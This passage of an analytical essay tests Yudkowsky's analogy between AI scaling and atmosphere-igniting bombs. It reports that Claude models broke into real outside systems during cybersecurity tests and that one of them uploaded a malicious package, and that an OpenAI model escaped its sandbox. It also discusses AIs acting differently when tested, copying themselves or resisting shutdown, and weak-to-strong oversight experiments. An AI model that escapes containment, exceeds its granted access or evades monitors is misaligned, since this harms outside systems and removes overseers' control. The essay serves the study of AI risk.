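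These figures don't show whether each model pays for itself. A company can earn back what it spent on one model and still lose money because it is already paying for a larger one. Developers keep going because they expect to profit. Customers' spending makes that expectation believable, and investors cover the losses.

This makes the incentive less reliable than Yudkowsky's image suggests, since investors will eventually stop funding bombs that cost more than the gold they produce. But developers would run out of money when computing got too expensive or investors lost patience, which has little to do with how close they are to the threshold. Developers can also keep going through a long run of losses if they expect to profit later. Anthropic had about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure, and it is hard to see how it could pay for these without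 selling more capable models.

### OpenAI's pauses

One developer, OpenAI, did halt some of its training in 2026. On 7 August it determined that its upcoming model, Astra, might have critical cybersecurity capabilities. That month, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks, on its latest models intended for release. It also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

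*Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a second, broader pause. OpenAI halted all training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model gained limited access to the internet. When work resumed, frontier training had no live internet access, and a central system could cut off a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

The pauses count against the strongest version of the incentive claim, that a developer never stops while there is more money to be made. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic were both preparing to sell shares to the public. Anthropic said it did not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that the disagreement could put the two companies on different release schedules. OpenAI accepted that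 risk even though no law or treaty restrained Anthropic.

Caution also imposed a continuing burden. The new monitoring added an estimated 20% to the computing it covered, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*. Under the new procedures, staff must pause a run if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is a false alarm, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026).

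But the September pause lasted eleven days, and OpenAI could keep selling its existing models. Bostrom expects a leading developer to be able to pause only until a competitor catches up, and he put leads at a few months, well over eleven days. In the race model, too, when teams can see each other's capabilities, the leader's safety rises with the size of its lead, so a short pause is what one would expect from a company still racing.

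OpenAI was also responding to something it had already seen, whereas developers in Yudkowsky's comparison would have to give up a profitable step before anything went wrong, and keep refusing it while others offered to take it. The large run that OpenAI held back in August comes closest to this, but the company said the delay was to gather evidence before proceeding.

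## The threshold claim: is there an unknown point past which everyone dies?

Yudkowsky's claim about the threshold has three parts: at some level of capability an AI system would kill everyone, nobody can calculate that level beforehand, and weaker systems won't give people enough warning to stop below it. Someone can accept one part and reject another. For example, if weaker systems gave good warning, developers wouldn't need to calculate the level, because they could increase capability slowly and stop when things started to go wrong.

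### An AI that can write the next AI

Yudkowsky's most obvious candidate for the threshold was an AI better than people at building AIs, since each improvement would also improve the researcher. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models this loop mathematically. Without its random element and its constants, the model comes to:

growth in capability per year = capability^(1 + ε)

Here ε is how strongly research output responds to more research labour, minus how quickly new ideas get harder to find. If ε is zero, capability doubles at regular intervals. If it is negative, each doubling takes longer than the last. If it is positive, each doubling takes less time, and at ε = 1 it takes half as long as the one before, so capability becomes infinite in a finite time. That is impossible in reality, but the formula shows how a small difference in ε could separate steady growth from runaway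 growth. The model's values for ε are assumptions, and nobody knows the true value.

A runaway would kill everyone only if the AI also had the means to defeat any human resistance and goals that gave it a reason to. An AI that did what its makers intended would kill nobody, but Yudkowsky thinks nobody knows how to make one. That is why he can talk as though capability alone sets the threshold. But a breakthrough in alignment could raise the threshold or remove it.

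His evidence for speed came partly from the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero taught itself the game in three days, and he recalled an estimate that it had spent only about half an hour at the level of human players. But Go favours fast learning because its rules are fixed and a program can play itself millions of times. AI research needs expensive training runs, and developers have been automating it gradually. They already use their models to write much of the code for the next ones.

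Yudkowsky predicted that superintelligence would kill everyone before lesser AIs had killed a million people. That forecast still allows for lesser AIs causing disasters that kill 100,000, so he was not predicting that there would be no warnings at all.

### No equation for AI

The wartime fear that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere proved unfounded, as did many later predictions of disaster. Reason (2023) listed some of them, including a forecast that 75 per cent of animal species would be extinct before 2000, and concluded that people should treat fears about AI with some skepticism.

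That is a fair reason to distrust people who predict disaster, but physicists dismissed atmospheric ignition by calculation, and nobody has done the equivalent for AI. One obstacle is that a model's abilities are hard to predict. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) explains that scaling laws, formulas relating a model's performance to its size, data and computing power, reliably predict its "loss", a measure of how badly it predicts text. But the loss is a poor guide to which individual tasks the model will be able to do.

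This matters for a proposal that OpenAI made in November 2026. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before passing each successive limit, and would measure progress partly by perplexity:

perplexity = e^loss

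A perplexity of 10 means the model is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options. OpenAI picked this measure, which developers can already forecast. O'Shei (2026), in *Perplexity cannot serve as a frontier safety gate*, objected that perplexity depends on how a model divides text into pieces and can't predict what an AI agent will do with access to a real service.

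Perplexity could still be useful as a warning sign, since a model that predicts text much better than any before it probably deserves a closer look. But someone has to choose the cutoff. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the proposal gives neither the first cutoff nor the evidence a developer would need to pass it. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, called it a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but a limit without a number does leave developers in the position Yudkowsky described, not knowing where the threshold is.

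The other obstacle is that nobody can list all the ways an AI might cause a catastrophe. *Dark Speculation* (2025) treats total losses the way an insurer would, as the number of harmful events combined with the size of each one. An insurer can estimate both from past claims. For extreme AI risks, researchers first have to imagine the events, and they can't be sure they have thought of the important ones. LA-602, the 1946 report on atmospheric ignition, raises a similar concern when it mentions less simple modes of burning, but it had far fewer possibilities to cover.

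Expert estimates of the risk vary widely. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) compares AI models' answers with those of 1,321 AI researchers. The researchers' median estimate was 5%, but the middle 90% of their answers ran from 0% to 70%. The models' answers clustered around 10%, but their agreement is weak evidence because they learned from much the same text. Even detailed plans for restraint depend on guesses. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) uses a 75% chance of catastrophe if development goes ahead at full speed and 40% if governments cap each company's risk, and describes both figures as judgements.

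### Tegmark's Compton constant

Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, told the Guardian in May 2025 that developers should still calculate the chance of losing control of a superintelligence before they build one. He put it at about 90%. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark co-wrote, named this probability the Compton constant.

The name is unfortunate, since LA-602 gives no odds. It comes from the disputed story about Compton's limit. The paper calls the story apocryphal and retells it with a limit of three in 100,000, ten times the figure in Pearl Buck's account.

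Engels and colleagues tried to measure part of the Compton constant by having weaker AIs supervise stronger ones in four games. They estimated that, at one fixed gap in ability, supervision would succeed between 9% and 52% of the time, depending on the game. Supervision gets harder in these games as the gap grows, but a game with a referee is very different from a superintelligence trying to escape, and the paper presents its results as a first small step.

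Tegmark's demand could be useful even if the answers are poor. A company that publishes a number has to publish the assumptions behind it, which others can attack. If one company arrives at 1% and another at 60%, they will have trouble claiming that anyone understands the risk. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) makes a similar but more modest proposal to try to estimate how often each promising method of controlling AI would work.

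### What tests and safety cases can establish

Developers mostly rely on capability tests, which measure whether a model can do particular dangerous things, such as break into computers. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels, "High" and "Critical". The company won't deploy a model that reaches "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. OpenAI also calls these levels thresholds, but people chose them, and they may lie far below the fatal level, which would make them useful, or above it.

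Showing through tests that a model will never do something is much harder than showing that it can. If a model behaves well in N independent trials, the usual 95% upper limit on its rate of bad behaviour is about 3 ÷ N. A thousand clean trials are therefore consistent with a failure rate of up to 0.3%, and lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million clean trials. These limits only apply to situations like the ones tested. A model might behave differently if it can tell it is being tested, or if it has a real opportunity to take over, which nobody can safely offer it.

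A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes arguments that a system is incapable of serious harm from arguments that it is capable but its makers have restricted it. Incapability is the stronger reassurance, and it was easy to argue for ChatGPT in 2023. As models improve, developers have to depend more on restrictions, and therefore on predicting how a capable system will respond to them.

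Aviation and nuclear engineers write safety cases against numerical targets. Engels and colleagues cite American limits of one fatality per 100,000 flying hours and one damaged reactor core per 10,000 years of operation. Engineers can support such figures with long records of similar machines and well-understood parts. OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) that it wanted structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run continued, but it described full safety cases as an aspiration, because each new level of capability brings new complexity. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) adds that existing AI safety cases concentrate on deployment but should cover a system's whole life. This gap is serious for Yudkowsky's threshold because he expects the danger to arrive while a lab is building the system.

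### Gradual progress

Many critics doubt that the threshold exists. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that AI will transform society over decades, as electricity did, because people and institutions adopt new tools slowly. They distinguished what a system can do from the power it has over the world, and argued that people would require an AI to perform well on less important tasks, where dangerous behaviour would show up, before letting it run something important.

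*Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, similarly rejects the comparison of AI to a sudden nuclear strike as "a misleadingly simple analogy". It prefers a comparison to nuclear winter, in which the harm builds up after the explosions. Clara Collier, reviewing *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine Asterisk in 2025, objected that the book depends on a sudden leap in AI's abilities but hardly argues for one. If progress is gradual, researchers can study each generation of AI and use what they learn on the next.

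AI could improve gradually and still cross a sharp threshold, though gradual progress is the best objection to Yudkowsky's claim. In LA-602, the ratio of cooling to heating changes smoothly with temperature, but a drop from 1.01 to 0.99 would have been enough for the air to burn. An AI's chance of defeating humanity might also rise smoothly, until some system judges that it would win and tries. Yudkowsky and Soares make a related point about space probes, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't repair after launch. Even if AI improves gradually, there will be a first system able to kill everyone, and the methods that controlled earlier systems will have to work on it at the first attempt.

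How much researchers can learn from those earlier systems depends on how closely they resemble the dangerous one. Researchers should learn a lot if models improve by a few per cent a month and fail in the same ways, but they may draw the wrong conclusions if a model starts to behave differently once it could defeat humanity.

AI development can also end badly without runaway growth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* gives an example in which AI research moves so much of its labour into oversight that capability no longer explodes. Capability still grows exponentially, while oversight grows roughly as its square root. When capability has increased 10,000-fold, oversight has increased only about a hundredfold, even though nearly all the labour now goes into it. The example assumes that oversight research gets harder much faster than capability research, which may be wrong. But under these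 conditions, people could lose control gradually rather than because of any one training run.

### The break-ins of 2026

Between 30 July and 9 September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had given the models internet access. One model, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly, but found no attempt at concealment.

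In *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, Heath (2026) reported for Time that OpenAI's August pause came after an unreleased model had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

These incidents are warnings that people noticed, so they count against any version of Yudkowsky's argument in which the first sign of trouble is the end of the world. They are also far from a catastrophe. The Claude models were carrying out an assigned task in an exercise meant to involve hacking. An AI that hid its actions to pursue a goal of its own would be much closer to what he fears.

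But they also weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's reassurance. The models reached outside systems during testing, before anyone had decided they were reliable enough to have that access.

What the break-ins can't do is show how far away the threshold is. In nuclear physics, warnings sometimes can. When Enrico Fermi's team built the first reactor in Chicago in 1942, they piled up uranium and graphite in layers and counted neutrons as they went. Below the critical size, the count follows a simple rule:

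neutron count ∝ 1 ÷ (1 − k)

Here k is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. At k = 0.9 the pile multiplies its stray neutrons by 10, and at 0.99 by 100. The inverse of the neutron count, plotted after each layer is added, falls toward zero and would reach it at the size where the reaction sustains itself, so Fermi could predict when the pile would reach that size. Nobody has a similar way to predict the threshold for AI. Four break-ins in one summer might mean that the threshold is near, or only that companies ran more hacking tests and misconfigured some of them.

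### What survival teaches

No AI model so far has killed everyone. Whether that should make people more or less worried about the next one depends on what they believed beforehand.

Suppose that exactly one of ten steps is fatal and that each is equally likely to be the one. The hazard, the chance that the next step crosses the threshold given that no earlier step did, starts at 1/10. After one safe step, nine remain and the hazard is 1/9, then 1/8, and so on. After n safe steps:

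hazard = 1 ÷ (10 − n)

Now suppose instead that every step carries the same hazard, h, but nobody knows its size, and any value from 0 to 1 seems equally likely at first. Each safe step makes high values of h less believable. After n of them, the probability density of h is (n + 1)(1 − h)^n, and its average is:

hazard = 1 ÷ (n + 2)

This is Laplace's rule of succession again, with no disasters in the record.

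| Safe steps so far | One fatal step among ten | Unknown constant hazard |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 50% |
| 1 | 11% | 33% |
| 2 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 5 | 20% | 14% |
| 9 | 100% | 9% |

So the same record of survival can make the next step look twice as dangerous as the first or less than a third as dangerous. If the hazard is constant and known, surviving one step doesn't change the estimated risk of the next. Engels and colleagues make this assumption for a control system that people must rely on repeatedly. If each step carries a 10% risk of losing control, the chance of having kept control falls below half at the seventh step.

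None of these assumptions is very realistic. Someone who starts with a hazard of 50% should be surprised to survive five steps, since the chance of that was only one in six. The ten-step version assumes that one of the steps is certain to be fatal. If there is only a 50% chance that any of them is, then after five safe steps the chance that a fatal step lies ahead has dropped from 50% to 33%, but the hazard of the next step has risen from 5% to about 7%.

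Real training runs also differ from one another, and developers may improve their safeguards between runs. Surviving ten small steps is little evidence about whether we would survive a large one.

### Bombs have no goals

An AI's danger depends on what it tries to do, but a bomb has no goals, and the same amount of the same material explodes in the same way whoever built it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers used to think this difference helped the sceptics. Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, recalls arguing to Yudkowsky in January 2025 that an AI would need to have wants before it could want to kill everyone. He now counts his arguments from that time among the first that occur to people, and says these have well-known replies. After reading Yudkowsky and Soares's book, which he found better than he had expected, he remained very uncertain about the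 risk.

A common reply to the point about wants is that an AI can be dangerous without feelings if it keeps choosing actions that lead to some result, as a chess program does, and people are in the way. Yudkowsky's comparison is too gloomy in one respect, because a large AI might be safe if its goals were good, while a bomb big enough to ignite the air has no goals and can't be made safe that way. The comparison is also too mild, because an AI might hide its size from inspectors, copy itself or resist the people dismantling it, and a bomb does none of these things.

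A better algorithm, different training or internet access can also make an AI more dangerous without a larger training run. Yudkowsky allowed for better algorithms, but a reader who takes his comparison literally will look for the danger only in the biggest data centres. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) published another objection to the nuclear analogy, that AI's spread is much harder to restrict because tens of firms and countries develop it. This objection hardly applies to Yudkowsky's version, since he imagined weapons made from laundry detergent for the same reason.

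Some critics would rather drop such comparisons altogether. Jacob Stern considered several popular ones, including nuclear weapons, in The Atlantic in March 2023 and concluded that AI is beyond comparison. Matthew Barnett argued in 2024 that people choose analogies for the feeling they produce and then mistake them for arguments. Someone who compares training an AI to raising a chimpanzee, which may one day attack its owner, could have picked a golden retriever. Similarly, someone could replace the gold-spitting bombs with airliners, which also got larger because larger ones made more money, but had no size past which they would kill everyone.

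*Analogy Bank for AI Safety* offers a defence based on how a proper argument by analogy works. A conclusion that holds for one thing also holds for another if the two are similar enough in the ways that matter to that conclusion. Other differences are irrelevant, so it doesn't matter that AI isn't radioactive. But the bombs are deadly because a big enough one ignites the air, and whether AI has a similar threshold is the question in dispute. The airliner comparison has the same weakness, because it assumes that AI has no such threshold.

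Barnett asked instead for detailed arguments about real AI systems. He said he expected AIs to improve step by step, with people inspecting them and selecting the ones they trust. That expectation also relies on a resemblance, between the AIs of 2024 and much more capable ones.
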